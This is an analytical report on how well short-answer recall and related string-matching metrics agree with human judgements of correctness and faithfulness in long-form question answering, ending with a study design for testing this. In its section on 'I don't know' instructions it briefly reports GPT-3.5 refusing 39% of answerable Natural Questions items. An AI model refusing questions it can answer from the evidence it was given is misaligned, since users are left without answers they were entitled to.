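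Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) confirm in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* that whole-answer exact match is unsuitable for models that write in sentences. They sampled 200 questions from four datasets, including HotpotQA, discarded 39 whose gold answer was wrong, and marked eight models' answers to the remaining 161. Whole-answer exact match had an average Pearson correlation of 0.22 with the human verdicts, compared with 0.40 for F1 and 0.85 for the best LLM judge, Qwen 2.5 72B. One of the eight models never gave an answer identical to the gold answer, so its exact-match score was always zero and the correlation could not be calculated.

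Ho and colleagues did not test strict match, but their examples show where it would help and where it would fail. It would accept a long explanation that ends with the right date, "30 April 1916", when the gold answer is "30 April". It would reject "Two field goals" when the gold answer is "2". It would also accept "Actor, screenwriter, film director, film producer and singer" as the profession that two people shared, because the gold answer is "actor", although the human annotator marked that answer wrong. Questions about jobs were also the hardest for Qwen, whose correlation with human judgements fell to 0.35 on them.

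### Questions with several correct answers

A good answer to an ambiguous question such as "Who won the mayor race in St Petersburg, Florida?" has to name the winners of several elections. ASQA, the dataset that Stolfo used, breaks each of its 6,316 ambiguous questions into more specific ones, each with its own gold short answer. Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues (2022), in *ASQA*, score a long answer by the share of these gold answers that it contains, then average over all the questions:

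string-match score = (1/*m*) × Σₖ (1/*nₖ*) × Σᵢ 1[*aₖᵢ* occurs in *Lₖ*]

Here *m* is the number of ambiguous questions, *nₖ* is the number of gold answers to question *k*, *aₖᵢ* is one of those answers, and *Lₖ* is the long answer. If every question had only one gold answer, this would be the same as short-answer recall.

The mayoral question has three more specific versions, and the correct answers are Rick Kriseman for 2017 and 2013 and Bill Foster for 2009. One model wrote that Kriseman won in 2016, when there was no election, and that Rick Baker won in 2017, then added that Kriseman beat Baker in 2017. The response contains Kriseman's name but not Foster's, so it scores 2/3 even though it never mentions 2013 and contradicts itself about 2017.

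Implementations can also differ in how they search for the gold answer. *run eli5 eval*, a scoring script that supports ASQA, normalises both texts, then searches for the gold answer without checking word boundaries.

Xian and colleagues tested how well this kind of score agrees with human ratings of individual answers. Seven models answered 50 ASQA questions, which left 343 answers after the researchers removed refusals and invalid responses. People rated each answer for correctness (whether it contained factual errors) and informativeness (whether it gave enough relevant information without repetition). The researchers do not specify which rating they used for the correlations.

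The study's string score, called "exact match", uses the definition from ASQA. It almost certainly checks whether the gold answers appear within the text, because requiring the whole text to match would have given nearly every answer a zero, leaving almost no variation to correlate with human judgements. The table compares this score with grades from GPT-4o, which was given detailed grading instructions.

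| Model that wrote the answers | String match (Spearman) | GPT-4o with detailed instructions (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.26 | 0.67 |
| Solar-10.7B | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Overall | 0.41 | 0.55 |

String match agreed with human judgements about as well as GPT-4o with ordinary instructions (0.42), and better than Claude 3.5 (0.33), Gemini 2.0 (0.32) and ROUGE-L (0.11). The differences between the models that wrote the answers are hard to interpret because each supplied only about 49. With so few answers, a true correlation of 0.4 could easily be measured as anything from about 0.13 to 0.61, and only Solar's figure falls outside that range. GPT-4o also agreed least with people on Solar's answers, so the ratings of those answers may have been unusually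 noisy or unusually similar to one another.

Short-answer recall does not penalise long answers, because adding text can never lower the score. The study also reports that string-based metrics do penalise them, but its evidence comes from ROUGE-L and BERTScore, which compare the whole answer with a reference and fell as answers grew longer.

The system-level evidence comes from Stelmakh and colleagues, who compared four systems and two sets of human-written answers. The annotators who wrote one set could see the gold short answers and background passages, while those who wrote the other saw only the ambiguous questions. One of the systems, JPR, is a retriever whose "answer" is the top Wikipedia passage it finds.

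The researchers then judged answers from all six sources to 45 questions, without knowing which source each answer came from. For "facts covered", they recorded the share of the more specific questions that a reader could answer correctly from the text. For "overall preference", they compared answers in pairs, giving one point for a win and half a point for a tie.

| Source | Average length (words) | String match (%) | Facts covered (%) | Overall preference (%) |
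|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, no passages | 62.5 | 10.3 | 8.4 | 21.1 |
| T5, one passage | 63.0 | 33.6 | 25.7 | 41.1 |
| T5, five passages | 71.6 | 41.0 | 28.0 | 36.7 |
| JPR, top passage | 196.8 | 45.0 | 36.1 | 37.8 |
| People, question only | 73.5 | 51.8 | 52.7 | 74.4 |
| People, gold answers provided | 64.8 | 98.4 | 94.3 | 88.9 |

The study does not report a correlation for the string-match score, but the Pearson correlations calculated from these averages are 0.99 with facts covered and 0.90 with overall preference. The second figure is very uncertain because there are only six sources, and its approximate 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.99.

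The human and automatic averages also cover different sets of questions. The string-match scores come from the full development set of 948 questions (200 for the people who saw only the question), while the human judgements cover 45 questions. The highest string-match score was almost guaranteed, because the annotation software warned people if their answer left out a gold short answer.

Among the three systems that used retrieval, JPR ranks first on string match, T5 with five passages second and T5 with one passage third. The order is the same for facts covered. On overall preference, T5 with one passage ranks first, JPR second and T5 with five passages last. JPR's passage contains more of the gold answers, but it is about three times as long as the T5 answers, and Stelmakh and colleagues think the judges liked it less because it was less concise.

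The reversal is weak evidence, though, because each source took part in only 45 comparisons. The scores of 41.1% and 36.7% correspond to 18.5 and 16.5 points, so the order could have changed if two verdicts had been different.

Results on ASQA also show that agreement can depend heavily on whether the comparison is between sources or individual answers. Disambig-F1, another ASQA metric, uses a question-answering model to extract a short answer from the long text and compares it with the gold answer. Across the six sources, it correlates at 0.99 with facts covered and 0.93 with overall preference. On the individual ASQA answers that Xian and colleagues collected, its correlation with human ratings was only 0.23.

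### Why the correlations differ

| Study | Rule | What people judged | Answer-level correlation | System-level correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breck and colleagues | Token recall with a cut-off | Whether a short response answers the question | 0.78–0.80 | 0.92 (Kendall) |
| Wang, Cheng and colleagues, Natural Questions | Containment (whole-answer match for FiD) | Whether the direct answer agrees with the gold answer | 0.69 | 0.90 |
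| Adlakha and colleagues | Strict match | Whether the answer is accurate and meets the user's need | 0.53 | – |
| Adlakha and colleagues | Token recall | The same | 0.60 | – |
| Xian and colleagues | Share of gold answers contained | Correctness and informativeness of the whole answer | 0.41 | – |
| Stelmakh and colleagues | Share of gold answers contained | Facts covered | – | 0.99 |
| Stelmakh and colleagues | Share of gold answers contained | Overall preference | – | 0.90 |
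| Ho and colleagues | Whole-answer exact match | Whether the answer matches the gold answer or is a valid alternative | 0.22 | – |

The lowest figure is due to the matching rule. On the same answers, Adlakha and colleagues found a correlation with human judgement of 0.27 using whole-answer exact match and 0.53 using strict match.

Much of the remaining difference is probably due to what people were judging, although the studies also varied in other ways. Wang, Cheng and colleagues told their annotators to consider only the direct answer and ignore errors in any explanation after it. They also kept gold answers that were factually wrong and marked the systems against them. String matching works in a very similar way, so high agreement is unsurprising.

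Xian and colleagues asked people to look for factual errors anywhere in the response. An answer that names the right river but invents its source and length would pass under the first set of instructions and lose marks under the second. A test of faithfulness also has to consider the whole answer, so 0.41 is probably a better guide than 0.69 to the agreement to expect in such a test, even though the 0.41 comes from a much smaller sample.

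Agreement also depends on the type of question. A single name or date can be worded in fewer ways than the answer to an ambiguous question or one that asks for a list. In Wang, Cheng and colleagues' study, string matching missed about 10% of correct answers on TriviaQA, half the rate on Natural Questions. TriviaQA's lists of alternative names may account for some of the difference.

The share of correct answers also affects the correlation, even if the matching program works equally well. For the program that misses 20% of correct answers and accepts 4% of wrong ones, the answer-level correlation changes as follows:

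| Share of answers that are correct | Answers judged as people would judge them | Answer-level correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88.0% | 0.77 |
| 80% | 83.2% | 0.64 |
| 90% | 81.6% | 0.51 |

When most answers are correct, a failure to match is weak evidence that an answer is wrong, because the program misses more correct answers than there are wrong ones to find. If 90% of answers are correct, about two-thirds of those without a match are correct. The real data show the same effect. String matching agreed with people on 91% of ChatGPT-4's TriviaQA answers, with a correlation of 0.67. It agreed on only 85% of GPT-3.5's answers to Natural Questions, but the correlation was higher, at 0.73, because GPT-3.5 gave more wrong answers. A low correlation for a strong current model may therefore mean only that the model rarely makes mistakes.

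Systems are much easier to rank when their scores are far apart. ASQA's six sources ranged from 10.3%, for a model without any passages, to 98.4%, for people who had the gold answers. Some of Su and colleagues' systems were also far apart, and the human comparisons support the conclusion that FiD answered more of the Natural Questions test correctly than BART-large did. They do not support ranking RBG above FiD based on its 0.42-point lead on HotpotQA, because string matching gave FiD a lead three times as large over ChatGPT-3.5 in a comparison where people preferred ChatGPT-3.5.

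## How well the score agrees with human judgements of faithfulness

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured how well short-answer recall agrees with human judgements of faithfulness, a gap that Ji and colleagues pointed out in 2022. Indirect evidence suggests that the agreement is weak for individual answers. Across systems, recall and faithfulness sometimes rise together, but a change that makes a model more faithful can lower its recall.

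### The human ratings from 2022

Su and colleagues collected human ratings on 50 search queries from MS MARCO, not on the questions they used for short-answer recall. Three annotators, all researchers or students in computer science, scored each RBG and FiD answer from 1 to 3 on fluency, relevance and factual correctness.

| Aspect | FiD, mean | RBG, mean | Prefer FiD (%) | Prefer RBG (%) | Tie (%) | Fleiss' kappa |
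|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 2.62 | 2.70 | 12 | 26 | 62 | 0.65 |
| Relevance | 2.34 | 2.50 | 18 | 48 | 34 | 0.33 |
| Factual correctness | 2.07 | 2.41 | 4 | 62 | 34 | 0.47 |

If the percentages are shares of the 50 questions, RBG won on factual correctness 31 times and FiD twice, a difference far too large to be chance. But the two systems had identical short-answer recall on Natural Questions, and RBG led by only 0.42 points on HotpotQA. Either RBG's advantage was specific to the MS MARCO queries, or most of it wasn't reflected in short-answer recall. We can't tell which, because nobody rated the answers to the Natural Questions and HotpotQA questions.

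Two systems are also too few for a meaningful correlation. Any two points lie on a straight line, so the coefficient can only be 1 or −1, or undefined if the systems tie. The correlation between human ratings and recall is 1 on HotpotQA and undefined on Natural Questions. The annotators did not check the answers against the retrieved passages, so their ratings are closer to a measure of correctness than of faithfulness.

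The choice of queries may also have favoured RBG. Su and colleagues sorted the queries into five levels by how much the reference answer overlapped with the retrieved documents, and drew ten from each. If the levels covered equal ranges of overlap, the top one held about 7% of all queries but supplied 20% of the sample. RBG's lead over FiD in ROUGE-L was 0.08 points on the full set and 1.04 points on the queries with the highest overlap. Its lead with human judges would probably have been smaller on a random sample.

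Two further comparisons tested parts of RBG. On factual correctness, annotators preferred the version with the reader in 45% of cases and the version without it in 25%. They preferred the version with extra pretraining in 47% of cases and the version without it in 23%. Agreement between annotators was low, with kappas of 0.06 and 0.08 respectively. The percentages are consistent with 150 individual votes. If they were calculated that way, a kappa of 0.06 means that two annotators gave the same verdict about 39% of the time, compared with 36% expected by chance.

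Even with such low agreement on individual questions, the overall lead of about 67 votes to 38 can be real. But the low agreement means that recall can't usefully be compared with the human votes answer by answer. The averages can't be compared either, because Su and colleagues do not report recall for the reduced versions of RBG. The list of tables in Su's thesis shows the same evaluations and no table that correlates recall with human ratings.

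### K-Precision and the 544 labelled answers

The faithfulness half of *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* has much better labels. Adlakha and colleagues gave their four models the passages known to contain the answer, and sampled 50 questions from each of three datasets, for 600 answers. Two graduate students compared each answer with its passage and decided whether the passage supported it fully, partially or not at all. A third resolved disagreements. Fleiss' kappa was 0.71.

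The researchers dropped cases in which the passage was irrelevant, which left 544 answers. Of these, 85.3% had full support, 9% partial support and 5.7% none. In one unsupported case, Flan-T5 answered "1835" to a question about when graphite replaced lead in pencils, although the passage explains that pencils never contained lead.

Adlakha and colleagues then counted full support as faithful and everything else as unfaithful, and correlated several automatic scores with these labels.

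| Score | What it measures | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as judge | Whether the answer uses only the passage | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| K-Precision | Share of the answer's words that occur in the passage | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Q² | Whether the passage gives the same answers to questions generated from the answer | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | Whether the answer uses only the passage | 0.24 | 0.24 |
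| K-F1 | Word overlap between answer and passage, in both directions | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| K-Recall | Share of the passage's words that occur in the answer | −0.14 | −0.11 |

The figure of −0.14 is for K-Recall, which measures how much of the passage the answer repeats. K-Recall does not use the gold short answer, so this figure does not supply the missing result for short-answer recall. A faithful one-sentence answer repeats very little of a long passage, so there is no reason to expect it to have a high K-Recall.

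K-Precision, the best of the scores that only count words, is simple to calculate:

K-Precision = (words of the answer that occur in the passage) / (all words of the answer)

Suppose a passage states that Vienna lies on the Danube, which rises in the Black Forest and flows into the Black Sea. The answer "Vienna lies on the Danube, which rises in the Swiss Alps" has nine words if the program ignores "the". Seven of them occur in the passage, so K-Precision is 78%. Short-answer recall gives this answer full credit because it contains "Danube".

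K-Precision does not depend on word order, however. If the passage says that the Danube rises in the Black Forest and flows into the Black Sea, an answer that swaps the two places still scores 100%, and it also passes short-answer recall. Adlakha and colleagues note that a model could also get a perfect K-Precision by copying the whole passage.

Neither the main tables nor the appendices give the correlation between short-answer recall and the faithfulness labels. The researchers published their annotations, so someone could calculate it, but the result would need careful reading because so few of the answers were unfaithful. If a share *p* of answers contains the gold answer and a larger share *q* is faithful, the highest possible correlation is:

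*r*max = √(*p*(1 − *q*) / (*q*(1 − *p*)))

If 85.3% of answers are faithful (*q*) and, say, 60% contain the gold string (*p*), the coefficient can be at most 0.51, even if every answer containing the gold string is faithful. A coefficient of 0.3 on these data would therefore indicate stronger agreement than it would if the maximum were 1.

*The Coverage Illusion* (2026) describes a related problem with human ratings of a commercial retrieval system, which averaged 4.78 out of 5 for faithfulness. When nearly every answer gets the same rating, chance-corrected agreement measures such as Krippendorff's alpha can fall to about zero even if the annotators are perfectly consistent. The averaged ratings still had a Spearman correlation of 0.59 with a model's ratings, so they contained some information.

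### Models with high recall and low K-Precision

The averages for Adlakha and colleagues' four models allow a rough system-level comparison. The main tables report token recall for answers written from retrieved passages, but K-Precision for answers written from gold passages. An appendix adds K-Precision for the answers written from retrieved passages, so both scores are available for the same answers.

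| Dataset | Model | Token recall (%) | K-Precision, retrieved passages (%) | K-Precision, gold passages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Flan-T5 | 54.0 | 96.6 | 94.0 |
| Natural Questions | Alpaca | 48.8 | 80.9 | 69.4 |
| Natural Questions | GPT-3.5 | 58.0 | 81.5 | 65.5 |
| Natural Questions | Llama-2 | 59.3 | 83.3 | 69.4 |
| HotpotQA | Flan-T5 | 71.3 | 91.2 | 92.1 |
| HotpotQA | Alpaca | 57.5 | 87.0 | 87.1 |
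| HotpotQA | GPT-3.5 | 66.8 | 80.6 | 81.4 |
| HotpotQA | Llama-2 | 69.8 | 81.8 | 75.8 |

On Natural Questions, Llama-2 has the highest recall, but Flan-T5 is far ahead on K-Precision with either kind of passage. For answers written from retrieved passages, the Pearson correlation between the two scores is −0.03 on Natural Questions, 0.00 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on TopiOCQA, the conversational dataset. With four models, a coefficient has to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level, so these values are not evidence of a strong relationship, but they don't rule one out either.

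Much of Flan-T5's advantage probably comes from its short answers. On Natural Questions, its entire output equalled the gold answer 41% of the time, compared with less than 1% for Llama-2. A name copied from the passage has a K-Precision of 100% and contains no invented detail. Flan-T5's training data also included Natural Questions and HotpotQA. A comparison among models that all write full paragraphs could give different results.

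A more informative comparison kept the model the same but changed the instruction, telling the model to reply "I don't know" if the passages did not contain the answer. On Natural Questions, GPT-3.5's recall fell from 58.0% to 34.1%, while its K-Precision rose from 81.5% to 96.3%. On HotpotQA, its recall fell from 66.8% to 40.1%, while its K-Precision rose from 80.6% to 93.7%.

Some of that rise follows from the scoring, because the researchers treated "I don't know" as if it were in the passages. GPT-3.5 was also too cautious, refusing to answer 39% of the Natural Questions items for which the retriever had found the gold passage. But a refusal invents nothing, so the fall in recall did not indicate lower faithfulness. Llama-2's results show a weakness of K-Precision. Its recall fell from 59.3% to 44.0%, and its K-Precision fell from 83.3% to 76.5% because it often explained its refusals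 in words that the passages did not contain.

### A reported correlation of 0.39

*Faithfulness metric fusion* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) appears to report the missing correlation between short-answer recall and human ratings of faithfulness. Its "lexical match" metric counts an answer as correct if it contains the gold answer. For long answers to Natural Questions, lexical match correlated with human ratings at 0.39 on a five-point scale, and at 0.36 with the ratings reduced to yes or no. It ranked first among the metrics that did not use a language model as judge, ahead of BERTScore (0.38), which compares the words of two texts by their meaning in context, and ROUGE-L (0.24). The best language-model judge reached 0.66.

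But the annotators rated how well each answer agreed with the gold answer, not how faithful it was to sources. Their instructions were to treat the gold answer as true even if it was out of date. The system under test, a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, answered closed-book, so there were no passages for its answers to be faithful to. The 0.39 is therefore a correlation with correctness, close to the 0.41 that Xian and colleagues found on ASQA.

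The paper also leaves some doubt about which text the program searched for. The annotators judged the long responses against the "long answer" passages in Natural Questions. A generated paragraph would almost never contain an entire Wikipedia passage word for word, and without any matches there would be no correlation to report. Malin and colleagues had this problem with whole-answer exact match. So the program probably searched for the short gold answer, which would make lexical match the same as short-answer recall.

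The question-answering data had only 100 human judgements, so the approximate 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.39 runs from 0.21 to 0.54. The lead over BERTScore could be due to chance.

In a second dataset, the model was given the transcript of a conversation and answered questions about it. Lexical match had the highest correlation of any metric, at 0.46, compared with 0.43 and 0.23 for two versions of the language-model judge. This is closer to a test of faithfulness because the model had a source. However, the annotators again compared its answers with the gold answers, and the prompt asked for concise answers, so the result provides little evidence about unsupported statements in a long paragraph.

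Malin and colleagues also trained a small model to combine the metrics. On held-out long answers, the combination reached 0.80, against 0.66 for the best single metric. Lexical and exact match together made up 19% of the weight. String matching may therefore be more useful combined with other metrics than alone, although the held-out answers were only part of a small sample.

The same three researchers' earlier survey, *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025), explains their choice of labels. It describes correctness and relevance as "directly aligned with faithfulness", and lists the study by Adlakha and colleagues among evaluations of faithfulness in question answering. Under that definition, any correlation with correctness also counts as a correlation with faithfulness.

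### Answers scored for both coverage and support

Some evaluations score the same answers for both coverage (how much of the expected content they include) and support (how much of what they say is backed by the sources). These evaluations come closest to directly testing whether recall agrees with human judgements of faithfulness, but a model usually makes at least one of the two judgements.

*Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 systems on five long-form datasets, using questions whose documents contained enough information for an answer. On the ELI5 questions, it measured claim recall, the share of the statements in a reference answer that the system's answer also makes. This resembles short-answer recall with several longer gold answers per question. MiniCheck, a checking model,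 supplied the support score.

The researchers' own method, RHIO, trains a model to recognise unfaithful answers. They first switch off the parts of the model that copy information from the documents, which makes it produce realistic errors. They then train it on faithful and unfaithful answers, each labelled as such. When the model generates an answer, they steer its word choices away from unfaithful ones.

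| System | Claim recall (%) | Support score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 81.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 51.7 | 74.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.1 | 55.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 47.9 | 73.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, RHIO | 42.1 | 82.5 |
| Llama-2-13B, ordinary fine-tuning | 47.7 | 71.6 |
| Llama-2-13B, RHIO | 42.8 | 82.9 |

Across all 13 systems, the Pearson correlation between the two columns is 0.66. It falls to 0.47 without the two versions of Self-RAG, a method whose answers covered less than a fifth of the expected claims. Strong models tend to do well on both measures, which is consistent with coverage and faithfulness having a common cause. But RHIO raised the support score by 9 to 11 points and lowered claim recall by about 5, so anyone using claim recall to judge faithfulness would have concluded that RHIO reduced it.

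Human ratings in the same study agree about support but make the findings on coverage less clear. People rated 200 answers from four systems for completeness, meaning whether each answer included all the relevant information in the documents.

| System | Fully supported (%) | Completeness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.5 | 4.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 82.6 | 3.7 |
| Llama-2-13B, ordinary fine-tuning | 76.8 | 3.2 |
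| Llama-2-13B, RHIO | 87.5 | 3.8 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.88, but four systems are too few to establish it. Human judges found that RHIO improved both completeness and support, whereas its claim recall on ELI5 fell. The human sample may have come from other datasets, and the two measures use different standards, since a reference answer leaves out much of what the documents contain. Huang and colleagues' claim recall may therefore have penalised RHIO for choosing different but equally relevant material. This problem is less likely with a gold short answer, because a factual question usually has only one correct answer.

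Stolfo gives the most direct figures for individual answers. He sorted sentences by whether the answer they came from contained a gold string and whether a checking model found support for them. The rounded totals for Pythia 12B on ASQA imply a correlation of roughly 0.15 to 0.21 between the answer containing a gold string and the sentence being judged supported.

That correlation is low, even compared with those for correctness. It was measured on individual sentences from one fairly weak model, and support from the training data counted as well as support from the retrieved passages. The correlation might be stronger for a more capable model, or weaker, since such a model could supply more gold answers from memory.

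Answer length is a likely reason for the weak link, because it affects the two qualities in opposite ways. In a NIST evaluation of retrieval systems, reported in *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026), longer answers within a topic tended to cover more of the expected points. The average Spearman correlation was 0.42 in one batch and 0.72 in another. The systems also differed in other ways, so length may not account for all of the difference in coverage.

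*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) deliberately varied answer length by giving a model 50 questions, ten of them from HotpotQA, with three prompts that asked for a short, a neutral and a detailed answer. A GPT-5.1 judge scored the 150 answers for faithfulness. Each additional 100 tokens lowered the score by 0.126 on average, after adjustment for the prompt and the dataset. When answers differ a lot in length, the longer ones therefore tend to have higher recall and lower faithfulness, which lowers the correlation between the two.

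Other evaluations measure both correctness and faithfulness, but they don't test how well short-answer recall agrees with human judgements of faithfulness in long answers. *Attributed Question Answering* (2022) reports exact match and human ratings of support for systems that answered Natural Questions. Raters judged answers to 1,000 questions, but the answers were short, so they contained little besides the requested fact for the passage to support. The *SIGIR 2025 -- LiveRAG Challenge Report* (2025) describes a competition in which a Claude model scored each answer separately for correctness and faithfulness, and both scores counted towards the final ranking. Correlating the two scores would show how two judgements by the same model relate, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with human labels.

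Some newer scores combine the two qualities. *Beyond Relevance* (2026) counts an expected fact only if the answer cites a document that contains it. Short-answer recall would also count a fact given from memory without a valid citation. The rest of the answer can still contain unsupported statements. The paper scores answers with a language model and calls human annotation at this scale infeasible, which is probably also why nobody has run the direct test.

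There is also reason to doubt that models automatically become more faithful as they learn more. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites the October 2026 results of a leaderboard that tests whether summaries stick to their source. The latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI hallucinated in 6.5% to 19.2% of their summaries, compared with 5.6% for GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. The newer models would probably do better on a set of factual questions, so a ranking by short-answer recall could easily differ from this one. However, summarisation is a different task from question answering, and the newer models may write longer or more ambitious summaries.

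### Checking each statement against the sources

Support checkers such as MiniCheck measure what short-answer recall leaves out. The procedure for a long answer is:

1. A program divides the answer into separate statements.
2. The checker receives each statement together with the source documents.
3. It decides whether the documents support the statement.
4. The evaluator averages these decisions over all the statements.

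Suppose an answer says that Vienna lies on the Danube and that the Danube rises in the Swiss Alps. If the passage supports only the first statement, the support score is 50%. The method doesn't require a gold answer, so it also works for "why" and "how" questions. But an answer can score 100% without addressing the question.

MiniCheck is a small language model trained only to decide whether a document supports a claim. According to *InFi-Check* (2026), MiniCheck's developers trained it on artificially constructed pairs of documents and claims. This is much cheaper than having people label thousands of examples, and the resulting checker can run on every sentence of a large evaluation.

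The standard test of such checkers is LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 datasets in which people have labelled whether a document supports a claim. Its test set has 29,320 claims. Because most claims in some of the datasets have support, a checker could get a high accuracy by accepting everything. The benchmark therefore uses balanced accuracy, which *HalluGuard* (2025) defines as:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP))

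TP is the number of supported claims that the checker accepts, and FN is the number it rejects. TN is the number of unsupported claims that it rejects, and FP is the number it accepts. A checker that accepts every claim scores 50%, as does one that guesses at random.

Hobbs and Hinson compared their system, GauntletScore, with the best results on the public leaderboard as of 15 November 2026. GauntletScore breaks each claim into parts and asks up to three models from different companies about each part. It counts evidence against a claim only when two of the models agree. The table also includes the results for MiniCheck that *HalluGuard* reports. LFQA contains claims from long-form answers, RAGTruth contains claims by models using retrieved text, and ExpertQA contains answers to specialists' questions.

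| Checker | Average of 11 datasets (%) | LFQA (%) | RAGTruth (%) | ExpertQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck-7B | 77.4 | 86.7 | 84.0 | 59.2 |
| nimble-v4-max | 79.5 | 89.0 | 90.5 | 60.4 |
| GauntletScore | 79.5 | 89.3 | 87.8 | 60.0 |

The best checkers perform well on the two datasets that most resemble long-form question answering with retrieval. A checker that accepts 89% of supported answers and rejects 89% of unsupported ones would have a correlation of 0.66 with human labels on a set where 85.3% of the answers are supported. On Adlakha and colleagues' answers, the correlation was 0.50 for K-Precision and 0.55 for GPT-4. The comparison is approximate because LFQA labels single claims, while Adlakha and colleagues labelled whole answers.

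On ExpertQA, all three checkers do only a little better than guessing, so a high average on the benchmark may not mean that a checker works well on medical or legal questions.

The kinds of error a checker makes also affect the score. Used alone, each of the two fast models in GauntletScore accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones, on average across the 11 datasets. If a checker with these rates scored two systems, one with 85% of its statements supported and the other with 95%, it would accept about 81% of the first system's statements and about 86% of the second's. It would rank the systems correctly but shrink the 10-point difference between them to less than 6 points, and nearly half of the statements it rejected from the first system would be supported.

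If these errors are independent, an answer with ten fully supported statements has only a 31% chance (0.89¹⁰) of passing all ten checks. The average share of accepted statements is therefore a safer measure than the share of answers in which the checker accepts every statement.

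## How to test the score on your own system and report it

An evaluator who wants to treat short-answer recall as evidence of faithfulness can run the missing test on their own systems. People label the faithfulness of a set of long answers, and the evaluator checks how well recall on those answers agrees with the labels. The study has six steps:

1. Every system answers the same questions, with the same prompt and length limit.
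2. The evaluator saves the exact passages that each system received for each question.
3. Two annotators mark each statement in an answer as supported by the passages, contradicted by them or absent from them. A third settles disagreements. They see the question, the passages and the answer, but not the gold answer, the recall score or the system's name.
4. Other annotators, who do see the gold answer, mark whether the answer gets the requested fact right.
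5. The evaluator correlates recall with the faithfulness labels, both over individual answers and over system averages.
6. The evaluator repeats the calculation with answer length held constant.

### Collecting the labels

The labels that Adlakha and colleagues used (full, partial or no support) are a good starting point. Pairs of annotators gave the same verdict on 86% of answers.

Labelling each statement takes longer, but a single label for the whole answer loses information. In one example, GPT-3.5 wrote that dragonflies reach about 30 miles per hour, cruise at about 10–15 and can cover 100 body lengths per second. The passage gives a maximum of 22–34 miles per hour, a cruising speed of about 9.9 and the same 100 body lengths. The annotators marked the answer partially supported, whereas statement labels would probably record two supported statements and one contradicted one. The evaluator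 can still derive a yes-or-no label by counting an answer as faithful only if every statement has support.

Annotators who know the gold answer may look for it and judge the rest of the paragraph less carefully. The matching program searches for the same string, so their labels and the score would then agree partly because both depend on whether that string appears.

You need correctness labels to tell whether recall tracks faithfulness or only correctness, and they have to cover the same answers as the faithfulness labels. Adlakha and colleagues labelled correctness and faithfulness on separate samples, so their data can't show how the two relate within an answer.

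The questions should also include some where the retriever missed the evidence. Recall is most likely to mislead on these, so leaving them out would make the score look more reliable than it is.

### How precise the correlation will be

The usual way to calculate a confidence interval for a correlation *r* from *n* independent pairs is Fisher's transformation:

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*))

The 95% limits are *z* ± 1.96/√(*n* − 3), which the evaluator converts back with *r* = (e²ᶻ − 1) / (e²ᶻ + 1). Adlakha and colleagues kept 544 answers for their analysis. For a correlation of 0.20 over that many answers, *z* is 0.203 and the margin is 0.084, so the interval for *r* is 0.12 to 0.28. The method is approximate for yes-or-no labels and for very small samples.

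| What the evaluator compares | *n* | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, all independent | 544 | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.28 |
| Answers, if the four to each question are near copies | 136 | 0.20 | 0.03 to 0.36 |
| Systems | 6 | 0.90 | 0.33 to 0.99 |
| Systems | 15 | 0.90 | 0.72 to 0.97 |
| Systems | 20 | 0.90 | 0.76 to 0.96 |

The 544 answers come from four models that answered the same questions, and all four can fail on a hard question, so the true uncertainty is between the first two rows. A bootstrap that resamples whole questions, keeping all the answers to each one together, gives a more accurate interval.

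Pooling answers from several systems can also create a correlation that doesn't exist within any of them. If one system is better than the others at both recall and faithfulness, its answers will raise the pooled correlation. The evaluator should also calculate the correlation within each system to find out whether the score can identify that system's bad answers.

When you compare systems, adding questions can't make up for having too few systems. With six, even a measured correlation of 0.90 is compatible with a fairly weak true relationship. Each system also needs enough labelled answers. If 85% of a system's answers are faithful, a sample of 50 has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15/50), or about 5 points. If the systems' true rates also have a standard deviation of 5 points, about half the variation in the measured rates is noise, and even a score that tracked the true rates perfectly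 would correlate with the measured rates at only about 0.7. With 200 answers per system, that correlation rises to about 0.9.

Fifteen systems with 200 answers each make 3,000 answers, which is a lot for people to read. People can instead label a few hundred and test a support checker against those labels. If the checker agrees with the labels well enough, it can be used for the rest.

### Choosing systems and questions

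When nearly all answers are faithful, the highest possible correlation is low, however good the score is. If 60% of answers contain the gold answer, it changes with the share of faithful answers:

| Faithful answers | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.80 |
| 85% | 0.51 |
| 95% | 0.28 |

An evaluator who tests only careful systems on easy questions will therefore find a weak correlation, almost regardless of how well recall tracks faithfulness. Harder questions, incomplete passages and a few less careful systems all bring in more unfaithful answers. It also helps to report the percentage of faithful answers among those with the gold answer and among those without it, which most readers will find easier to interpret than the coefficient. For example, if 85% of answers are faithful and 60% contain the gold answer, a correlation of 0.20 means that about 91% of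 the answers with the gold answer are faithful, compared with 76% of those without it.

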